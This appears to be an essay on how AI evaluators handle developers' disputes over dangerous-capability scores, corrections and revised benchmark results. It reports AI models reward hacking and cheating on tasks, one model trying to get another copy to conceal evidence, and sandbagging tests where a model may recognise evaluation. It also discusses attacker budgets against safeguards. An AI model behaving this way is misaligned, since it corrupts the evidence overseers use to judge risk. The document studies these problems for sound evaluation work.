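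The most serious objection to unequal standards is that they can make the estimates useless. Suppose ten models each have a 10% chance of being above the threshold. If missing a dangerous model is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the company should treat all ten as above the threshold, although on average only one is. But if the evaluator just reports "above the threshold" ten times, readers can't distinguish these models from ten that are almost certainly dangerous. The problem gets worse when evaluators add caution at several stages. If they count doubtful successes, pick the highest of several runs and then add a safety margin, nobody can tell what the model actually did.

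Evaluators should keep their best estimate separate from the decision rule. They should apply the same standards of evidence to corrections that raise a score and those that lower it, both when estimating the score and when estimating the probability that the model is above the threshold. Caution should apply only when someone compares that probability with the limit set by the decision rule. For each of the ten models, the report would give a 10% chance of being above the threshold and recommend precautions. A reader who weighs missed dangers against unnecessary precautions differently can then reach a different decision from the same estimate.

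When estimating how likely a developer's claim is to be true, an evaluator should consider the developer's motives. A developer close to a threshold usually gains from a lower score, so the evaluator has reason to doubt an unsupported claim that the test scored its model too high. Once the evaluator has reproduced the fault, the developer's motives no longer matter much.

Even with the separation, a developer has less reason to volunteer what it knows if it expects bad news to have immediate consequences and good news to need long checks. This is another argument for requiring developers to report errors in both directions as a condition of seeing the draft.

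### How the treatment of cheating changed METR's estimates

METR's results for two OpenAI models show how much can depend on a scoring judgement. METR adjusted these results after reviewing its own runs, not in response to developer corrections.

According to OpenAI's playbook, the first analysis of GPT-5.4 gave a time horizon of roughly 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

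METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how such reviews work. METR runs a model six times on each of more than a hundred tasks. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, and staff flag others by hand. Several people then examine the flagged runs and decide how to score them. METR also checks whether the model had enough tokens, so its review can catch some understated results as well as overstated ones.

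The three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned earlier are much further apart. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested in its ReAct harness, so the treatment of those runs matters a great deal:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mark them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
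| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The estimates differ so much because of how METR calculates a time horizon. It fits a curve relating the chance of success to the time a human expert needs for the task, then finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. For a strong model, the longest tasks largely determine where that happens. Discarding Sol's cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of its informative long tasks, so it had little data to determine the crossing point. METR also considers any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and two of the three estimates are above that.

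The choice can affect how a model ranks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

How METR scores cheating attempts could also change a safety decision. Suppose a company's policy required extra safeguards at 40 hours. If we read METR's standard interval as a probability, Sol has about a 2.5% chance of being above 40 hours, well under the 9% limit. If METR discards the cheating attempts, its best estimate for Sol is above 40 hours. A developer that wanted to avoid the safeguards would have a strong interest in how METR scored a small number of runs.

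Each of the three treatments can bias an assessment of whether a model is dangerous. Marking a cheating attempt as a failure assumes that the model couldn't have done the task honestly, while counting it as a success assumes that it could. Discarding the attempt avoids both assumptions but may remove the hardest tasks. If the evaluator can't rerun the task with the loophole closed, it can publish all the estimates, as METR did with Sol.

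An invalid success may still be evidence of a dangerous capability. NIST counts an unintended solution as cheating even when the model broke no stated rule, because the test then doesn't measure what the evaluator wanted to measure. That is a sensible scoring rule, but a model that passes a hacking task by breaking into the grading software has shown some ability to hack. The evaluator should remove the success from the score and still describe it in the report.

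METR based its risk conclusion on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, rather than on any one of the three numbers. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. It did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research, or that it reached the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) goes further and places Sol below "High", the level under "Critical". METR's published conclusion doesn't settle whether that is correct, and it relies partly on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI, Sol's developer.

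### Refusals and deliberate underperformance

A model may score low on a dangerous-capability test only because it refused some of the tasks. Suppose a model solves 38 of 100 hacking tasks, fails 37 and refuses 25. Its score is 38%, which seems well below a threshold of 50%. But it solved 51% of the tasks it attempted, and its score would be 63% if it had solved every task it refused.

OpenAI recommends that reports state whether refusals affected the results and, if so, how many samples they compromised. Readers can then work out a range like the one above, but only a further test can narrow it. SecureBio asks developers for versions of a model without safety filters or safety training, so it can measure what someone could do after getting around the safeguards. Evaluators who can test only the public product often can't measure this, and Charnock and colleagues warn that the product's safeguards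 can hide the true limit of a model's abilities.

The safeguard test counts the refusals in the model's favour. A developer might argue that they should also lower the capability score, because they are real behaviour and a model that refuses is safe, but that would credit the developer twice for the same protection.

Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is harder to detect because a wrong answer can look like an honest mistake. Even a modest suspicion of it can affect the decision. In the earlier example, a score of 40% gave a 2.3% chance that the model was above the threshold. Suppose the evaluator believes that a sandbagging model is equally likely to be above or below it. A one-in-seven chance of sandbagging then raises the overall chance of being above the threshold to the 9% limit.

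Apollo Research tested GPT-5.5 for sandbagging by leading it to believe that high scores might cause its developer to remove the ability or block its release. OpenAI reports that the model still answered at least 99.6% of questions correctly in each version of the test. Its private reasoning was less reassuring because it showed the signs of suspicion described earlier, which did not appear in any of the comparison samples. GPT-5.5 may not have been inclined to underperform, or it may have behaved well because it recognised the test.

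Access to a model's reasoning can help evaluators tell a refusal or a feigned failure from a real limit, as Charnock and colleagues note. It can't rule out sandbagging, because a model might learn to keep its intentions out of its reasoning. METR was somewhat reassured that Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI had detected and reported the misbehaviour, which included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence. METR said it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might only have become better at avoiding detection. It doesn't believe an ordinary pre-release evaluation can determine whether that has happened, because doing so requires deep access to the company's internal systems.

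Evaluators can also train a model further to bring out abilities that prompting alone doesn't reveal. A developer may object that this training taught the model something new, so the result overstates the danger. The objection is reasonable, and the evaluator should check whether the training material contained the knowledge being tested. The evaluator should also consider whether an attacker could do the same training. A skilled attacker often could if the developer has published the model's parameters.

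### Matching a safeguard test to the attacker

Safeguards that stop a curious teenager may fail against a team of professionals, so a safeguard result means little unless the report describes the attacker the evaluator had in mind. If the test was weaker than the strongest credible attack by that attacker, the result supports only a narrower claim. But OpenAI's playbook also warns that a test with too large a budget can exaggerate how likely or severe a problem is, so a developer's complaint that an attack was unrealistic can be justified.

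The evaluator can avoid many such arguments by describing the attacker before it starts. These profiles are illustrations, not an accepted standard:

| Assumed attacker | Resources in the test | An objection that could succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Casual user | An ordinary account, a few hours and no special skill | The evaluator used custom software that a casual user couldn't build. |
| Skilled individual | Several weeks, a few thousand dollars and public tools | The evaluator used confidential details of the company's filters. |
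| Well-funded group | Several months, specialist staff and custom software | The evaluator used privileged access that even this group couldn't obtain. |

A low success rate may offer little protection against an attacker who can keep trying. Suppose an attack works in 2% of attempts and each attempt costs $50, so that a success costs $2,500 on average. If the attempts are independent and nobody intervenes, an attacker with $100 can make two attempts and has about a 4% chance of succeeding, while one with $10,000 can make 200 and has about a 98% chance.

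The developer might reply that its systems would have banned the account after ten failures, and that the evaluator's account was exempt from bans. With ten attempts, the chance of success would be about 18%. This is a good correction if the developer really bans such accounts and the assumed attacker couldn't easily get another. The developer should have to demonstrate both. Until it does, the evaluator should keep its finding and note that the test did not include bans.

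The Frontier Model Forum lists overconfidence about attackers' limitations among the common flaws in safety arguments. A developer can easily make this mistake when it calls a test unrealistic. UK AISI used Codex, which is available to the public, to build its custom harness for attacking GPT-5.5's safeguards, so a skilled attacker outside government might have been able to build something similar.

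A claim that the safeguards are *weaker* than the evaluator found needs much less support. If an outsider breaks the safeguards with resources the assumed attacker would have, and the evaluator can repeat the attack, the evaluator should withdraw any statement that the safeguards can resist such an attacker. Before doing so, it should tell the developer privately, because a published description of the attack could help real attackers.

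Developers often respond to a successful attack by changing the safeguards. The change doesn't make the earlier result wrong, since the evaluator tested the version before the change. If the developer wants credit for the repair, the evaluator has to retest, and it should try variations on the attack as well as the original attack.

### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains some of the most detailed official commitments on these questions. According to the European Commission, its safety chapter concerns only the few companies whose models pose what EU law calls systemic risk. These companies can sign the Code or show another way that they comply with the law. The Commission can enforce the underlying rules from 2 August 2026 (*Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

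Companies that sign the Code promise to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, to minimise both under-elicitation and deception by the model. Their tests must match the elicitation abilities of the people likely to misuse the model in the scenario under study, as well as the tools and harnesses with which people are expected to use it. A signatory would therefore find it awkward to dismiss a strong harness as unrealistic if ordinary customers have the same one.

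Several of the commitments treat the two directions of error differently:

- Evaluation teams must have enough engineering support to find and fix bugs and refusals that might artificially *lower* a capability estimate. The same passage doesn't mention faults that raise one, although a general requirement for scientific rigour covers both.
- A company must include a safety margin when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for under-elicitation and for people getting around the safeguards. In the earlier example, the gap between the 50% threshold and the 43.3% needed to clear the model does the same job.
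- A company must update its report to the EU's AI Office if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for calling the risks acceptable has been materially undermined. New evidence that an evaluation was materially inaccurate can be such a ground. A correction that only makes the model look safer would not normally trigger this duty.

Signatories must also have qualified independent evaluators test their models for systemic risks. They are exempt if the model is similar to or safer than one that has already met certain safety conditions, or if they searched early and failed to find a qualified evaluator. A signatory that can't find an evaluator must account for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

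The Code gives further protection to independent evaluators who test a model after its release. If they follow the company's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities and meet some other conditions, the company may not retaliate against them. It also can't delay or block publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings without exceptional reasons, such as a material increase in risk from publication. That gives a developer enough time to prepare a correction, but it is too long to wait before warning the company's safety staff about a danger the evaluator has already confirmed.

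The commitments don't include a procedure for a developer to contest an outside finding, or a standard of proof for such disputes. But the developer must give the AI Office any available reports from its pre-release outside evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows. Sharing the reports doesn't imply agreement with them. The developer must also explain whether and how the evaluators' input affected its decision to go ahead. If the two sides disagree, the AI Office should be able to see both accounts. The office also receives at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and can ask for more.

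## Recording a correction and revising published results

When a developer disputes an outside evaluation, the EU's AI Office may see both accounts, but customers and journalists usually see only a number, which can change without notice. According to TNW's account of a Fortune investigation, OpenAI altered five figures in its GPT-6 Astra announcement after the launch. Astra's reported hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. The FrontierMath score listed for a rival model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. Fortune's reporter found the changes by comparing archived copies of the page.

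Some of these changes may have been good corrections. For example, two of Anthropic's scores on a medical benchmark went up, which didn't help OpenAI. But readers couldn't tell which changes were corrections and which were mistakes. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI, an AI data company, suggested that companies should have to say what changed whenever they revise a published figure. Evaluators should also do this when they revise their own results.

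### What the public record should contain

A correction record is a short entry, linked from the score, that lets a reader follow the dispute without asking either side. The table below lists suggested fields, filled in for OpenAI's complaint about GPT-5.6 Sol. The entries come from OpenAI's post and ARC Prize's public pages, and a dash marks information missing from those sources.

| Field | Entry |
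|---|---|
| Result in dispute | GPT-5.6 Sol on the semi-private ARC-AGI-3 games, official harness |
| Who raised it, and when | OpenAI, July 2026, after publication |
| Disputed setting | The harness discards the model's reasoning after each move and drops the oldest messages once the record passes 175,000 characters. |
| Evidence received | OpenAI's own runs on the public games: 13.3% with the official harness, 38.3% with both settings changed |
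| Tests the evaluator ran | — |
| Number of reruns | — |
| Old score and uncertainty | 7.78%; uncertainty — |
| New score and uncertainty | — |
| Decision and date | — (The score still stood on 22 November 2026.) |
| Reason for the decision | — |
| Unresolved disagreement | Whether a comparison of models should let them keep their reasoning between moves |
| Withheld, and why | The semi-private games, to keep them out of training data |

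All the gaps are in the evaluator's record. ARC Prize may have done a lot of work, since François Chollet described long discussions with OpenAI. But a reader can't tell whether ARC Prize reran Sol, decided that a rerun would cost too much, or never considered one.

The evaluator should give the uncertainty for both the original and revised scores, because a small rise may be due to chance. The number of reruns should include any that the developer disclosed running before it complained. Under "unresolved disagreement", each side should approve the sentence that describes its own position. The evaluator should also record rejected claims, because otherwise readers can't judge whether the accepted ones lean in one direction.

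### What existing standards ask for

Three recent documents already ask evaluators to record much of this information, though none of them was designed for disputes.

The best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science provides the most useful guidance on the technical work. It recommends that evaluators who find a problem document it, decide whether to rerun the affected parts, and note any fix. They should also keep the logs of any AI grader and the commit hash, which identifies the exact version of the test software. The document does not cover how to interpret results, which is the subject of many disputes.

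*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes 28 criteria for reporting tests of chemical and biological abilities. The standard is mainly for AI companies' own reports, but outside evaluators can use it too. To get full marks on one criterion, a report must summarise any notable uncertainties or disagreements over the results and explain how the company dealt with them, such as by consulting independent experts.

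McCaslin and colleagues give an example in which three of eight safety staff dissent. An outside panel backs the majority two to one, and the company keeps its risk rating but agrees to test the model again sooner. A similar description would work well in a correction record. However, the criterion concerns disagreements during the evaluation, and the standard does not provide for challenges made after publication. It also gives credit only for information in the report itself, so an evaluator who posts a correction elsewhere should also update the original report.

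*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a website that collects about 102,000 scores for 5,816 models from many sources. The site shows whether the developer or an outsider reported each score. It also flags scores for the same model on the same test that differ by more than 5% of the scale, and lists any known differences in setup. On the benchmark MMLU-Pro, for example, Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 and Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. The flag doesn't account for random variation or show which score, if either, is wrong.

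| Information | Network's best practice | STREAM | Evaluation Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version and settings | Yes | Yes | Yes, but often empty |
| Uncertainty | Yes | Yes, with the number of runs | Optional |
| Other setups tried | Yes, including discarded settings | Yes, for major variations | Differences between published setups |
| Disagreement | No | Yes, during the evaluation | Flags diverging scores |
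| Whether something newer has replaced it | Version numbers for the test | No | A status for the model or benchmark |
| Who challenged a score, when and with what evidence | No | No | No |
| Decision on the challenge, with reasons | No | No | No |
| Old and new scores side by side | No | No | No |

Adding the missing fields to a standard won't ensure that anyone fills them in. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the results they examined lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test. Their optional field for marking a benchmark as deprecated or superseded was empty throughout the collection. Evaluators should therefore keep correction records themselves and ask sites that collect results to link to them. Anyone can propose a new field for Evaluation Cards, and each proposal goes through a 21-day comment period.

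### Describing a private configuration

A developer may let an evaluator test a configuration but not publish its details. Readers still need to know roughly what it did, or they can't tell whether the new score answers their question. "The developer supplied an improved harness" is not enough. An evaluator could instead write something like this invented example:

> The harness kept the model's reasoning between requests and summarised older messages, but added no tools. The model could use 20 million tokens per task. Customers cannot buy this configuration. Without the summaries, the score fell from 52% to 44%. We have withheld the prompts at the developer's request, but a government institute read them and found no hints about the test tasks.

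This lets readers see what kind of help the model had and how much some of it mattered, without revealing any of the developer's code or prompts. Readers also learn that the score does not indicate what customers will get.

The last sentence of the example is based on an idea from McCaslin and colleagues. Under their standard, companies can leave out sensitive details without losing marks if they share them with an independent party, which then provides a statement for the report. The statement should answer a specific question, as it does here, because readers would learn very little from an assurance that the configuration was "appropriate".

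If the developer won't allow even this much, the evaluator should not publish the new score as its own finding. It can print the claim as the developer's statement and leave the original result in place. It should also say whether the missing details affect its conclusions, as under SecureBio's rules for redactions.

### Choosing the form of a revision

The evaluator then has to decide how to publish the outcome. The old score should stay visible whatever it decides.

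| Form | When to use it | What happens to the old score |
|---|---|---|
| Erratum | The evaluator made a mistake in a particular report, such as a miscopied score or a wrong setting. | It stays beside the corrected score, with the date and reason. |
| New version | The evaluator changes the tasks, grading, harness or calculation for every model. | It stays in an archived table under the old version number. |
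| Second labelled result | The first test was sound, and another setup answers a different question. | It stays in use, and both scores name their setups. |
| Developer's statement | The evaluator stands by its result, or the evidence doesn't settle the matter. | It remains the evaluator's score, with a link to the objection. |
| Withdrawal | The score supports no useful claim, and the evaluator can't repair it. | It stays on the page, struck through and left out of rankings. |

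People will already have quoted the old score, and they need a way to find out what happened to it. If the evaluator deletes it, outsiders can't tell a corrected mistake from a suppressed finding. An evaluator may have to remove dangerous details or leaked test questions from an old report, but it can leave the score in place and explain what it removed.

SecureBio publishes errata both when it discovers errors and when it changes its opinion. Labeling the two differently would help readers. If the evaluator measured a model correctly but now thinks the result is less worrying, the score hasn't changed, and calling the revision an erratum could lead readers to think it has.

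Evaluators should rarely withdraw a published result. If neither side can prove its case, the evaluator should keep the result and publish the developer's statement with it. Withdrawal would often suit a developer with an embarrassing score, even though it may look like a fair compromise. It is appropriate when, for example, a confirmed serving fault ruined the only run of a model that is no longer available.

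### How METR's revisions changed comparisons over time

METR revised its time horizons twice in early 2026. In January, it released Time Horizon 1.1, a new version of the whole measurement. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53, which brought the total from 170 to 228. Most of the removed or updated tasks were confusing, easy to reward-hack or wrongly scored. METR also replaced its own testing software, Vivaria, with Inspect, which UK AISI developed.

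METR re-estimated only 14 of the 33 models that had earlier scores. It left out the rest because some were no longer available, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed large changes to the harness, and others had been too far behind the leading models to affect the trend. The table shows some of the results in minutes, with METR's confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Old version | Version 1.1 | Change |
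|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0314) | 5.4 (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 (1.6 to 6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4 (1106) | 8.5 (4.0 to 16.1) | 3.6 (1.6 to 7.5) | −57% |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) | +55% |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 173 (81 to 411) | Not re-estimated | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) | +11% |

Estimates fell for the older models and rose for the newer ones, so progress looked faster. Since 2023, the time horizon had doubled every 165 days under the old version and every 131 days under the new one. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, but METR had to reuse the old estimates for the earliest models to calculate it. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the two versions measure slightly different things.

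Comparing scores from different versions can reverse a ranking. In the old version, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is ahead of GPT-5, by 173 minutes to 138. GPT-5 scores 214 in the new version, but GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has only an old score, so comparing those scores makes the older model appear better. An evaluator should therefore put the version number next to every score and keep models it hasn't retested out of the new table. It should also add a note explaining small changes. METR's November 2025 report gave GPT-5.1-Codex-Max 162 minutes, and the January announcement does not explain why the figure is now 173.

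METR also checked how much of the change came from the software. It compared five models on the old tasks and found that GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better under Vivaria. On the new tasks, three models got nearly the same time horizons with either system. METR concluded that most of the change came from the new task suite and random variation. It published the data for both versions so others can check.

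#### The calculation error

On 3 March 2026, METR fixed a mistake in how it fitted the success curves it uses to calculate time horizons. A penalty on steep curves (regularisation) had made every curve too flat. The strongest models still succeed at many of the longest tasks, so a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, which made their time horizons too long. Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier models.

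The same mistake generally understated the 80% horizon, the length of task a model completes 80% of the time. In METR's model, the 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/*β*), where *h* is the 50% horizon and *β* is the steepness of the curve. Suppose the penalty gave a model an *h* of 12 hours and a *β* of 0.6, and the correct values were 10 hours and 0.8. Correcting the error would lower the 50% horizon by 2 hours but raise the 80% horizon from about 1.2 hours to 1.8. Because one error can overstate one published figure and understate another, a correction record should list every figure that changes.

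METR needed only its stored results to make this fix, so it could correct a model's figure even if the model was no longer available. Comparisons remain valid as long as both figures come from after the fix. If a reader compares an uncorrected figure from January with a newer model's corrected figure from April, progress will look too slow. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or roughly a month of progress at the 89-day doubling time METR had estimated for the period since 2024.

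Finding one mistake also led METR to look for other weaknesses. It found that leaving out the public tasks would cut Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the model's extra success on those tasks came from RE-Bench, a small set of AI research problems. METR asked Anthropic whether it had trained on any of the public tasks, and Anthropic said it had not. METR thought the scores looked legitimate and kept the tasks in its main estimate, but it also published the lower figure, its question and Anthropic's answer. Evaluators could record an unresolved dispute with a developer in the same way.

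#### What this means for developers' corrections

METR's two revisions show how to publish a change once an evaluator has accepted it: apply it to as many models as possible, keep the old figures and separate the causes. They can't show how an evaluator should weigh a developer's evidence, because METR made both revisions itself, had all the data and did not have to decide whether to believe an interested party.

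Developers also had little commercial reason to report the calculation error, because it made their newest models look better.

How long a correction takes depends on its type. If a developer had reported the calculation error, METR could have recalculated every score from its files. A report of dozens of faulty tasks would have required new runs, and some older models' scores would have stayed uncorrected. When new runs are needed, the evaluator can immediately put a note beside the affected scores and publish the new version when it is ready, rather than rerun only the model whose developer complained.

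### Corrections that arrive just before a launch

A late correction may be made in good faith. Chen told Fortune that scores routinely shift in the last hours before a launch because the model version, settings, harness and grading may all still be changing. For instance, the draft announcement OpenAI sent to journalists gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, and the published one gave 99.99%, according to TNW.

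If a developer objects two days before launch and the evaluator needs a week to check the claim, the evaluator can publish on time with a note that the result is disputed, or delay publication.

The case for publishing on time is that many people decide around a model's launch whether to use or restrict it, and they need independent evidence then. If complaints could delay a report, a developer could launch a model with only its own figures published.

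The case for delay is that people tend to remember the first number they see, and many who repeat it will leave out the note attached to it. If the developer turns out to be right, the evaluator will have spread a false score when interest was highest. A rushed check may also introduce a new mistake.

Publishing on time seems the better default, because the evaluator can correct a score later but can't undo the time people spent without an independent result. The evaluator should delay only the affected score, and only if it has already confirmed a fault that could change the main conclusion. It should announce the delay and a new date, so that people don't mistake its silence for approval. It should still immediately warn the people responsible for the release about any confirmed danger.

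A pending-dispute note could read: "The developer says our harness removed information the model needed. We received this claim on 4 May, two days before publication, and have not yet checked it. If it is correct, the score is too low. We will report our findings by 15 May." The note gives the direction of the possible error but leaves out the developer's score, because including it would publicize a number nobody has checked. If the evaluator misses its deadline, it should update the note and explain why.

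### When the right comparison does not reach readers

ARC Prize clearly labeled Astra's two scores when it published them on launch day, but the wrong comparison still spread. TNW later acknowledged that its launch coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% without mentioning that the scores came from different harnesses. A follow-up article about whether Astra had reached human parity relied on the same comparison. Astra's other score, 62.7%, is fairer to compare with Sol's, and is about eight times as high rather than nearly thirteen, if the Standard harness had not changed since Sol's test.

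TNW deserves credit for correcting itself in public, but people who read only the earlier articles would not have seen the correction. Even ARC Prize gave inconsistent numbers. TNW noticed that Chollet gave Astra's Standard score as 66% in a post, while the published table had 62.7%.

Automatic warnings would only partly solve the problem. If Evaluation Cards listed both of Astra's scores, the 37-point gap between them would trigger a flag. But the flag compares scores for one model at a time. Sol has only one published semi-private score, so its entry would carry no such warning, and a reader could still compare the two models' scores.

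An evaluator can make the mistake less likely by including the harness in the benchmark's name, as in "ARC-AGI-3 Standard: 62.7%", and by ranking only scores from the same harness together. It can also write the comparison for journalists in a sentence such as "In the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and Sol scored 7.8%." When it revises a score, it should keep the same web address, put the correction at the top of the page, and notify the developer and any leaderboard or news outlet it knows has used the old figure. Outlets may ignore the message, so the evaluator should check the most widely read ones again a few weeks later.
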